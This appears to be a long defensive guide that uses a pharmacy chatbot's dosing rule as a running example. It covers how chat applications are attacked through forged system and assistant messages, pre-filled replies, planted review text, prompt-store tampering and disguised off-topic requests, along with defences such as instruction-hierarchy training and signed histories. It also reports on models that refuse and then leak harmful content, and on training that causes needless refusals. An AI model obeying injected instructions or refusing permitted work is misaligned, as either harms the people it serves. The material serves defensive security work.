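Here h is the hidden state, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change, but if it is below, the formula moves h up to τ. Capping a band of layers in Qwen and Llama this way reduced harmful replies to the persona attacks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

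The pharmacy probably couldn't use capping, because it rents its model through an interface that doesn't expose the hidden states. The three models were also much less capable than frontier models. And capping holds the model to the character its makers trained, not to the pharmacy's version of it, so the model could keep its trained persona and still stop following the dosing rule.

### Losing the persona and losing the policy

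The persona and the policy can each fail without the other, so the pharmacy can't reliably detect broken rules by monitoring the assistant's tone.

Suppose a customer gets the pharmacy's assistant to talk like a pirate, but it still declines to name a dose and sends her to the pharmacist. The assistant has dropped the persona the pharmacy gave it, which may be embarrassing, but it has followed the pharmacy's policy. With capping, Qwen similarly accepted the role of the insider-trading broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

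The fading of a persona can even make a model safer. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models instructed to be sarcastic became less harmful over 100 turns, and those instructed to be cold became more empathetic. PHISH might also help the pharmacy's rule hold as a side effect, since an assistant that has become disagreeable may be less willing to do a customer a favour.

The opposite failure, which a fictional frame can produce, is more dangerous. The assistant stays warm and professional but tells the parent how many millilitres to give. She has good reason to trust the answer because it sounds like the pharmacy.

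Franco found a related pattern in a sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed failures. About a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing but then supplied the harmful content. One reply declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things to recognise. In the pharmacy example, a reply might decline to advise on doses but then quote the amount the leaflet's table gives for a child of 16 kilos.

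The pharmacy can't use the low success rates on current models to estimate how often this would happen. Franco's requests were for things like ransomware and fraud, which Anthropic trains its models to refuse, and the tests didn't include an application's own system prompt. One task in the Rome challenge was to break an arbitrary restriction that the organisers had written into the system prompt, and its success rate was 48%, unusually high for the challenge. The dosing rule is a restriction of that kind, though a current model would probably follow it better than Minerva-7B followed the organisers' restriction.

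The pharmacy would learn more by testing its own rule. It could ask for doses as a worried parent, as a nurse, inside a story and at the end of a long, friendly conversation, and count how many replies contain a dose, whatever voice they are in.

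## Keeping the system prompt under the backend's control

A customer using a pharmacy's chat window can change anything her browser sends. A *backend-owned system prompt* is one that only trusted server code can set or change, so nothing she sends can become part of it.

Many websites let visitors alter messages that only the backend should write. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that connect a website's visitors to a commercial model, used on more than 10,000 sites. In eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, the visitor's browser stored the conversation history and sent it with every request, and the server passed it to the model without checking whether anyone had altered it. Seven of the eight let a visitor forge both system and assistant messages, while the eighth allowed only forged assistant messages.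 One plugin, on more than 130 sites, called the model provider directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site's access key and so let a visitor write the whole request.

### System messages in the client's list

Suppose the pharmacy installs one of the vulnerable plugins. The server puts the dosing rule first, then adds the list of messages from the browser. If the customer has inserted a message with the role `system` that permits individual doses, the model receives two system messages, and nothing shows that one came from the customer. She doesn't have to rely on role confusion, as she would with a forged notice inside a user message, because the server gives her message the real system label.

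Kaya and colleagues measured how much a message's role label affects an attack's success. They simulated an assistant that sells water bottles and tried to make it write computer code. They sent the attack text as a system, assistant or user message, with ten runs for each combination of role, model and system prompt. They modelled the three system prompts on real ones: a basic prompt that only described the sales job, a hardened one that also forbade unrelated tasks, and a specific one that explicitly forbade coding. The table gives the average attack success rate for five OpenAI models.

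| System prompt | Sent as system | Sent as assistant | Sent as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Hardened | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Specific | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Against the specific prompt, GPT-4.1-mini obeyed the forged system message all ten times and o4-mini twice, while the other three never did. Kaya and colleagues think the label has so much effect because providers train models to refuse overrides in user messages, but that training doesn't include hostile instructions under the system role.

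They also tried to get chatbots to reveal their system prompts on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56% and a forged assistant message on 55%. This comparison overstates the effect of the role label, since the plain request contained none of the attack text. The sites' owners would have had trouble noticing either kind of forgery, because the plugins' dashboards didn't display the forged messages.

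The defended design avoids the problem because the client sends only the new message, without roles or history. The most popular plugin's developers moved message handling to the server within about two months of the researchers' warning in October 2024. Another plugin's developers replied that some customers' workflows depended on modifying messages. They left the flaw in place and added a warning to the logs.

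Developers often copy patterns from the tools they use, so a tool's defaults matter. Version 7 of the AI SDK, a JavaScript toolkit for building AI applications, rejects system messages in the message list unless the developer opts in, according to Vercel's *Migrate AI SDK 6.x to 7.0*. Developers are supposed to pass their instructions through a separate option. In an example from an earlier version of the toolkit's README, the server passed the message list from the browser's request straight to the model, alongside a fixed system prompt. *ai is vulnerable to Prompt Injection* (2026), a notice from the security company Aikido, explains that every version up to 6.0.169 accepted system messages in such a list without warning, so a user could override the developer's instructions. Vercel added a warning in version 6.0.170.

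The opt-in setting, allowSystemInMessages, exists partly because older applications saved system messages in their stored chats, and those chats stop working after the upgrade. Vercel tells developers to use it only for messages that users can't submit or edit. A developer who switches it on to get old chats working could also let users submit system messages again. The new default covers only the system role, so an application that accepts the message list from the browser will still accept forged assistant turns.

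Control of the system role matters more now that some providers accept system messages in more places. When Kaya and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic's and Google's interfaces allowed only one system prompt, at the top, and returned an error if a request contained another, which blocked this attack by accident. OpenAI's interface already accepted system messages anywhere. As Willison noted, Claude Opus 4.8 introduced support for system messages partway through a conversation, and AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes the same change on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models.

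The feature saves money because adding an instruction at the end of a conversation leaves the cache intact. Anthropic can cache the processed beginning of a conversation and charge less for reusing it, but any edit to the system prompt at the top makes the cached copy useless. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* states that later system messages take precedence over earlier ones and over the system prompt. A forged system message in the pharmacy's chat would therefore outrank the dosing rule, provided it met the interface's rules on placement. Those rules are meant to keep requests well formed, and the interface has no way to verify who wrote a message.

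Anthropic warns developers to keep tool results, retrieved documents and web content out of system messages. However, it does recommend using a system message to relay a follow-up that the user types while the model is still working with its tools, along with an explanation of where the text came from. The user's text is then labelled as the operator's, and only the sentence around it identifies the user as the author. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic recommends the user role instead, because these models may mistake a system message that follows a tool result for an injection and ignore it. The pharmacy has little reason to relay customers' words as system messages on any model.

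Developers can use the *System Prompt Override Plugin* in Promptfoo's security-testing toolkit to check whether an application forwards client-supplied system messages to the model. The plugin sends a system message with a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a marker word. If the marker appears, the application forwarded the message and the model followed it. The marker can be missing even when the application forwarded the message, because the model may not follow it, so the developer should also inspect what the backend sends to the provider.

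### User values pasted into the system prompt

A backend that refuses all message roles set by the client can still let a user write part of the system prompt. GitHub's *System prompt injection* documents a rule for detecting this flaw with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for security flaws by tracing where users' data ends up. GitHub classes the flaw as an error and rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10.

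GitHub's example is a small chat server that reads the user's message and a "persona" from each request. It builds the system prompt by joining the persona to a fixed sentence that tells the model to be a helpful assistant and act as that character. The developer presumably expects a word like "pirate", but the value can be any text, so a user can name a character and then add several sentences of new rules. The server sends all of it under the system role, so the user's text becomes part of the developer's instructions, as in SQL injection.

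GitHub offers two fixes. In the first, the system prompt is a fixed text that instructs the model to adopt the persona the user provides but follow no other instructions in it. The server sends the persona in a separate message with the user role. The user's words are now labelled correctly, but the model must still work out where the persona stops and the instructions start. Sometimes the two can't be separated. For example, "A retired doctor who tells every parent the right dose" is both a description of a character and a request to break the pharmacy's rule.

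In the second repair, the server compares the persona with a fixed list of permitted values (pirate, teacher and poet) and returns an error for anything else. The user can't add her own text to the system prompt, and because only three prompts are possible, the developer can test them all before release. This is the better repair for an assistant that has to follow a strict rule. The pharmacy could use such a list for the assistant's language or for a choice between short and detailed answers.

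Some values, such as customers' names, can't be limited to a fixed list. The pharmacy may want its assistant to greet customers by name, but customers can type anything into the name field of their profiles. That text is still user input after the pharmacy stores it in its database. The backend can put the name in a user message rather than the system prompt, or leave it out of the model's input and let the web page add the greeting.

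Tool descriptions need the same care, because the model treats them as trusted text. In another of GitHub's examples, a developer inserts the user's chosen topic into a search tool's description. The repair is again a fixed description and a short list of permitted topics.

Retrieved documents can enter the system prompt too. Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 plugins collected text from the host website without separating the owner's content from visitors', and seven of them gave it to the model under the system role. On 13 of 100 randomly chosen shopping sites, the chatbot could repeat details from customers' reviews. The researchers then simulated a review containing a hidden instruction to search for a rival brand and show the results to the shopper. With the basic system prompt, the attack worked in 41% of runs across 11 models when the software appended the page's text to the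 system prompt, and in 13% when it supplied the same text under the tool role. For Claude Sonnet 4, the attack worked nine times out of ten with the text in the system prompt and once with it under the tool role. The pharmacy's backend should therefore supply leaflets and product pages as tool results, and preferably leave the reviews out.

### Forged assistant turns and pre-filled replies

Forging an assistant turn is less direct than forging a system message. An invented reply that states a dose contains no instruction, and works only because the model tends to stay consistent with earlier turns. Kaya and colleagues tested a more direct version, in which the forged turn contained the attack's instructions. Against the basic prompt, the three Gemini models wrote code in 97% of runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku complied every time, while the two Claude Sonnet models never did.

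A *pre-filled reply* is an unfinished assistant message at the end of the message list, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this to developers as a way to skip introductions, enforce an output format or keep the model in character during role-play. It is just as useful to an attacker. If a customer could end the list with the first half of a sentence that states a dose, the model would most naturally continue with a number, because it would already be past the point where it might have refused.

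OpenAI seems to have kept pre-filling from developers because it works well enough to get around some of the safety training, according to a reply written from the company's point of view in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*. Anthropic has since withdrawn support for it in Claude 4.6 and later models, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn quotes an error message from a request to Opus 4.7 saying that the conversation must end with a user message. This requirement prevents callers from supplying an unfinished reply for the model to continue, but they can still forge earlier turns because the interface accepts assistant messages that the model never wrote.

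Anthropic now checks part of the history, though its purpose is to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. Its newer models return their reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the application sends back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages that produced a block have changed. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

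If the pharmacy's browser client held the history, this check would catch a customer who edited an old message and left the thinking block after it in place. The pharmacy still needs its own protection, because the check wouldn't catch an invented conversation with no thinking blocks, and developers can choose to have mismatched blocks dropped, which lets the altered request through.

The surest protection is to keep the conversation on the server, or with the provider through a feature such as OpenAI's Threads. For applications that must keep the conversation in the browser, Kaya and colleagues suggest digital signatures. The server computes a short code from each message and a secret key, then sends the code to the browser with the message. When the browser sends the conversation back, the server recomputes the codes to check that they match. A customer who changes a word or a role can't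 produce the matching code without the key.

If the backend signed each message separately, the customer could delete a turn in which the assistant refused, or copy in a genuine turn from another conversation, and every signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the signature for each turn should cover the whole conversation up to that point.

### Stored history

Moving the history to the server takes it out of the customer's hands, but other people and programs can often write to the server's records. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a paper on the integrity of conversation histories, treats the store as a target in its own right. It describes one turn of a conversation with two formulas:

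C(t) = A(H(t), P(t))

r(t) = M(C(t))

Here H(t) is the stored history before turn t, and P(t) is the current prompt. The application's code, A, assembles them into the context C(t), from which the model, M, produces the reply r(t). The model receives only C(t), so it can't check whether someone has altered a turn in H(t). The attackers the paper considers include anyone who has broken into the database or the software in front of it, and other AI agents that can write to a shared memory.

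A message store can also contain forged system messages even if nobody has broken into it. Suppose the pharmacy's first version saved whatever message list the browser sent. A system message that a customer forged back then would still be in the database, and a backend that trusts its records would send it to the model with the full authority of a system prompt. An application that turns on allowSystemInMessages to keep old chats working would replay forged messages in this way.

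When the backend saves a message, it should assign the user role to text from the browser and the assistant role to text from the provider's response. It should leave the system prompt out of the stored conversation and add the current version to every request. Any system entry in an old record is then either a leftover or a forgery, so the backend can delete it. Changes to the prompt, such as an updated dosing rule, also take effect immediately in conversations that are already open.

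### Who can edit the prompt on the server

Storing the system prompt on the server keeps it away from the browser, but the prompt is then only as safe as that storage. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security start-up CodeWall, describes a March 2026 case involving Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. CodeWall reported that its autonomous agent had gained read and write access to Lilli's production database within two hours, without a password.

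By CodeWall's account, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 of the platform's endpoints, the addresses where software can send requests. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those wrote users' searches to the database. It handled the values in each request safely but inserted the field names directly into the database command, which made SQL injection possible. Among other data, CodeWall reported finding 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including system prompts. Lilli's prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, without changing the code. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any prompts.

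McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't mention the prompts, so it neither confirms nor denies that an outsider could have rewritten them.

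The public record leaves other questions open. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the security analyst Kiledjian (2026) finds the vulnerability credible but objects that CodeWall published no technical proof and blurred the difference between data it could reach, data it opened and data it took. According to SmarterX's summary of a Financial Times report, a source close to McKinsey said the agent had accessed only file names. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that CodeWall sells this kind of testing and that the story also serves as advertising. However, CodeWall's chief executive told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication.

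The claim of write access to the prompts is plausible, then, but nobody has published evidence for it. The design lesson doesn't depend on that claim. D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that if prompts are ordinary rows in an application's database, anyone who can write to the database can change the model's behaviour without releasing new code. D'Angelo says the same of the settings that control what the model retrieves.

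The Grok case shows a similar failure caused by an insider. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that, early on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this person had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

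It was the second such incident that year. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee for making an unapproved change. Both explanations come from the company. After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks on employees' changes and round-the-clock monitoring of Grok's answers, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could review each change.

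The pharmacy needs protection against both routes and can start by restricting write permissions. The program that answers customers needs to read the system prompt but not change it, so its database account should have read-only access to the prompt. An SQL injection through the chat service could then expose the prompt but not rewrite it. The pharmacy could also store the prompt with the application's code, outside the database that handles chats.

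Some people must be able to edit the prompt, so the pharmacy also needs to review changes. Requiring a second person to approve each change does little if the person making it can save it directly, as apparently happened at xAI. The software should enforce the approval by letting only the release process write to the live prompt. A pharmacist should probably be the one to approve changes to the dosing rule.

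Versioning means keeping every past version of the prompt, with its author and date, and recording which version produced each reply. If someone weakened the dosing rule on Tuesday and a colleague noticed on Thursday, the pharmacy could restore the old text and find the customers who had chatted with the assistant in between. CodeWall wrote that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs. Kiledjian replied that this depends on the organisation, since database audit logs and version records can reveal a change.

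An integrity check can catch a change that got past the other controls. When the reviewers approve a prompt, the release process computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Before each request, the backend hashes the prompt it is about to send and compares the result with the approved hash. If they differ, the backend stops the request and raises an alarm. The approved hash must be stored where a person with access to the prompt store can't change it, or an intruder could replace both the prompt and its hash.

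Developers can get much of this from the tools they already use for code. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a command, introduced in September, that creates and updates AI agents from files in the developer's code repository. The command prints the planned changes and waits for approval, but the person who runs it can approve them herself, so the repository's review rules have to require a second reviewer. If the pharmacy uses a judge, the judge's instructions need the same protection, because weakening them would be as useful to an intruder as weakening the prompt.

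### Why the prompt should hold no secrets

None of these controls stops a customer from finding out what the prompt contains. Kaya and colleagues extracted system prompts from 219 of the 300 live chatbots they tried, counting both kinds of forged message. Four of the 17 plugins sent the prompt to the visitor's browser in plain text.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* recommends that developers not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Even if the exact wording never leaks, an attacker can work out most of the rules by sending messages and watching how the assistant responds. If a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant for a dose three times and is referred to a pharmacist each time, they have learned the dosing rule without seeing the prompt.

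OWASP warns developers against putting credentials or access rules in the system prompt. If the prompt contains a password, anyone who extracts the prompt can use it. A prompt that says administrators may see all customer records, and leaves the model to decide who is an administrator, has a worse flaw than the leak, because users can persuade the model to give them access. OWASP recommends that conventional code outside the model make these decisions. For example, a pharmacy's backend should check a customer's login and fetch only that customer's orders, so that the model never receives anyone else's.

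Kaya and colleagues point out that a leaked prompt helps attackers, who can fit their wording to its exact rules. But a developer who assumes the prompt will leak loses little when it does. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own Claude apps. The pharmacy could publish its dosing rule too, and customers might find that reassuring.

OWASP also advises against relying on the system prompt for strict control of behaviour. Backend ownership controls who can set the prompt, but it doesn't ensure that the model follows it. In another of Kaya and colleagues' experiments, the attacker tried to make the shop's assistant post a malicious link to a staff-wide Slack channel. In one version, the attacker could write only user messages, and the system prompt was intact. The three Gemini models posted the link in all 90 runs, across all three system prompts tested. The five OpenAI models posted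 it in 2 of 150 runs. Both groups received the same instructions from the same software, so the difference came from the models, all of which are now out of date.

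## Training the responder to rank instructions

OpenAI's models resisted the Slack attack much better than the Gemini models, probably in part because OpenAI had trained them to rank instructions by role, a method it first described in April 2024.

### The order and the rule for conflicts

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from users and third parties. The researchers defined how a model should behave when instructions conflict, generated examples of such conflicts, and used them to train GPT-3.5 to ignore the lower-ranked instruction. The model became much more resistant to attacks, including types absent from its training, and lost little of its general ability. The original hierarchy ranked system messages first, user messages second, and tool outputs third. OpenAI later added a developer role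 between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn this order into a rule about sets of replies. The rule starts with every possible reply and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. Each role's instructions define a set of acceptable replies, and the model keeps only the replies that are also in that set. If none would remain, it skips that role's constraint:

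B₀ = all possible replies

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one reply; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the set of replies that the i-th role accepts, Bᵢ is the set that remains after the model has considered that role, and ∩ means the replies that two sets have in common. For the parent's question about the syrup, the rule works as follows:

1. System: the model maker's rules remove replies such as instructions for synthesising an illegal drug.
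2. Developer: the pharmacy's prompt removes every reply that gives a dose for an individual patient.
3. User: the parent asks how many millilitres to give her 16-kilo child. Every reply that would satisfy her is already gone, so the model skips the request.
4. Tool: the syrup's product page contains a planted line that tells the assistant to state the dose. The model skips this too.

The remaining replies include a referral to the pharmacist. If the parent had asked only for an answer in Spanish, the third step would have removed just the replies in other languages.

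Taken literally, the rule would make the model ignore the parent's request for Spanish if she also asked for a dose in the same message, because no remaining reply does both. Guo and colleagues presumably mean the model to drop only the conflicting instruction. The model would also follow a line planted in tool text that tells it to recommend a certain thermometer, because that line conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction, although the model shouldn't follow instructions in tool text at all. Finally, the model has to work out which replies an instruction excludes. If it decides that a dose in a story isn't a dose for a patient, it can apply the ranking correctly and still tell the parent the number.

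### How IH-Challenge trains the ranking

Guo and colleagues teach the ranking by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI describes three ways this can go wrong. The model may break the higher-ranked instruction only because that instruction was too difficult. Another model, if used to score the replies, may make mistakes. The model in training may also learn to score well by refusing anything suspicious.

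IH-Challenge, the set of training tasks that OpenAI released in March 2026, avoids the first two problems by using simple tasks that a program can check. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi", to write valid JSON (a data format) or never to reveal a PIN. Some tasks combine two to six such instructions. The grade depends only on whether the reply follows the higher-ranked instruction, so the program works whatever an attacker writes in the slot. A language model drafts the tasks, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. The researchers discard any task whose program misgrades the samples, then review the rest by hand.

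During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It reads the higher-ranked instruction, writes a message meant to make the model in training break it, and tests the message on that model. It sees whether the attack worked and can revise the message until it runs out of tests. The final version goes into the slot. The model in training answers it several times, the program grades each answer, and the training adjusts the model towards the answers that passed. The attacker doesn't learn from one task to the next, but its messages become harder to resist over time because it tests them on a model that is improving.

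In some training tasks, refusing is the wrong answer, which discourages needless refusals. For instance, the higher-ranked instruction may include a password and a note that it isn't confidential, so a model that won't reveal it fails. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in conversations about sensitive topics fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A pharmacy assistant trained without them might refuse even to mention that the leaflet has a dosing table.

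### Results for GPT-5-Mini

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks and compared it with the original model.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to human attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
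| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human attackers were 127 remote workers who could revise their messages after each failure. Those who broke a given combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually $510. The tasks were the same types used in training, so the result doesn't show how well the ranking carries over to other rules. The fall in unsafe behaviour is better evidence on that point, because the training tasks didn't include jailbreaks.

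In the test most like the dosing rule, the developer's prompt gives a maths tutor the answer to a problem, and the user tries to get it. The tutor may give hints but not the answer, just as the pharmacy's assistant may mention the dosing table but not read a dose from it. GPT-5-Mini resisted 97% of these attempts before the training and 99% after it.

The losses in chat win rate and user preference are small and would probably matter little to a pharmacy. But they show that the training also affected ordinary conversations, even though Guo and colleagues mixed in other tasks, such as writing, to prevent this.

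### Evidence that role labels gave no consistent order

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models often ignored the ranking even in trivial conflicts. They tested Qwen-7B, Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. In a typical test, the system message required at least ten sentences, and the user asked for a blog post of fewer than five. The conflicts covered six kinds of formatting rule, including language and capital letters, and each rule appeared equally often in the system message and the user message.

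The models followed 75% to 91% of the rules when the rules did not conflict. When they did, the models followed the system's rule in only 10% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to always follow the system's rule raised GPT-4o's rate on the simple prompts from 47% to 64%, the best result in the study. The models also had biases. For example, all six favoured lowercase text over capitals.

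Geng and colleagues then put both rules in one user message and attributed them to people of different standing. One rule came from a chief executive and the other from an intern, or one had the support of 90% of experts and the other of a minority. They measured how often three models chose the higher-ranked rule when they followed exactly one of the two:

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | Scientific journal over blog | Majority over minority |
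|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that these social cues influence models more than role labels do, perhaps because models learned the cues from ordinary text before being trained on roles. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each rule had the higher status half the time, so a model that ignored status would score about 50%. Compared with that baseline, the chief executive's authority hardly affected Qwen, and Claude chose the intern's rule more often than the chief executive's. Only the majority's opinion swayed all three models. The experiment also never set a social cue against a system message, so it doesn't show that a customer who claims to be a doctor would override the pharmacy's system prompt.

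The finding about role labels is more solid, but the models are old. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 newer model configurations for the AI-security company HiddenLayer. On average, the models kept to the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user. GPT-5.4 did so in 98.3%, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B in 95.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1%. The two studies used different conflicts and scoring, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully.

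The improvement is uneven. Qwen 3 235B kept to the system prompt in only 60.4% of conflicts. When a tool's output conflicted with the user's instruction and the model was supposed to follow the user, models did so 69.6% of the time on average, but Qwen did so only 5.4% of the time. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found that, of eight models, some favoured the system, some favoured the user, and others showed no effect of role.

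On IH-Benchmark, models were best at staying within permitted topics and opinions, with an average of 93.8%, and worst at obeying limits on which tools they could use, at 71.0%. When users asked directly for something the system prompt prohibited, a plain prohibition held in 78.3% of cases. Adding clauses that rejected attempts to override it or get around it with encodings raised this to 93.2%. The average fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed the wording of the refusal, probably in part because a reply then had to contain that wording to pass. The pharmacy could therefore state in its prompt that no message from a customer can change the dosing rule, and test whether this helps its own model.

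### Marking every token, and reasoning about the conflict

IH-Challenge changes a model's behaviour but not its design. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, changed the design by adding the role to every token, not just to the special tokens around a message. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Wu and colleagues gave each role its own list and added it to the token's:

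input for token m = E_token[xₘ] + E_role[hₘ]

Here xₘ is the token, and hₘ is a number for its source: 0 for the system, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The model learns the four role lists during fine-tuning. The software assigns hₘ from the message's real source, so a customer who pastes in a forged pharmacy notice can't change the number assigned to her text.

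Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B with instructions planted in outside data. When the training data contained no attacks, average robustness rose from 50.8% to 66.4%. The largest gain, from 4.8% to 40.4%, was against attacks that fake a finished answer and then give a new instruction. When the training data did contain attacks, the model resisted 99.2% of similar attacks with special tokens alone. The role embeddings helped mainly with less familiar attacks, raising robustness from 82.9% to 90.3%.

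These models had only 8 or 13 billion parameters, and all the tests were single exchanges. Wu and colleagues also report limited robustness to attackers who adapt to the defence. As with activation capping, the pharmacy would have to wait for its provider to adopt the method.

A model can also reason about the conflict before it replies. In *Control Illusion*, GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12% of its replies. Fewer than 1% of those replies followed only the user's rule, but about half followed neither rule. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason this way about every request. They took 7,192 tasks with rules that a program can check, and had Claude rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system prompt. A hint in the system prompt told the model to think about how the two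 messages relate and to follow the system prompt if they conflict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded replies that followed the system's rule.

The gains depended on model size. On a separate test of conflicting instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 34.8% with ordinary reasoning, 46.5% with the hint and 63.5% after training. The larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 71.1% to 91.0% with the hint alone, and training added only 1.5 points. A developer using a capable model may therefore get most of the benefit from a few sentences in the system prompt. The method also made most of the models more resistant to jailbreaks, though the training data contained no safety examples.

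### Assistants that leave their assigned purpose

A model can also drift from its instructions when an irrelevant request looks like part of its job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) gave models 21 narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments, and measured how often they accepted relevant questions and refused irrelevant ones. It asked some irrelevant questions directly and disguised others as part of the job. For example, the booking assistant should refuse a school exercise on fractions, but the disguised version presented the same sum as part of a compliance audit of a patient's transaction.

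| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Direct irrelevant questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Newer models have replaced all five. Answering a sum is harmless, but a customer could disguise a dosing question in the same way. If she asks how many days one bottle will last a 16-kilo child, she seems to be asking about her order, but the assistant needs the dose to answer.

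After a model had answered one disguised question, it was less likely to refuse later ones. Lei and colleagues left such an exchange in the conversation and asked further questions. In a human-resources job, Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%, and Mistral 24B's fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. Similarly, if the pharmacy's stored history contains one dose, the next could be easier to get.

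Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each question, telling the model to refer back to its system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still answered almost as many relevant questions. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 56.6% of relevant questions, down from 96.7%. The pharmacy would have to check that such a reminder didn't stop its assistant from tracking parcels.

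### When an attacker can try again

Recent models rarely fail on a single direct attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness for GPT-6 Astra on its instruction-hierarchy tests. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach to train its models, so these figures may overstate the models' resistance to people who attack in other ways.

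An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 2%, an attacker who makes 35 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.01%, the rate implied by OpenAI's figure for Astra, the chance is 1% after 100 attempts and 63% after 10,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, and some targets resist however often the attacker tries. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would be expected to succeed within 20 attempts in 98% of cases, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment,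 all 200 attempts failed.

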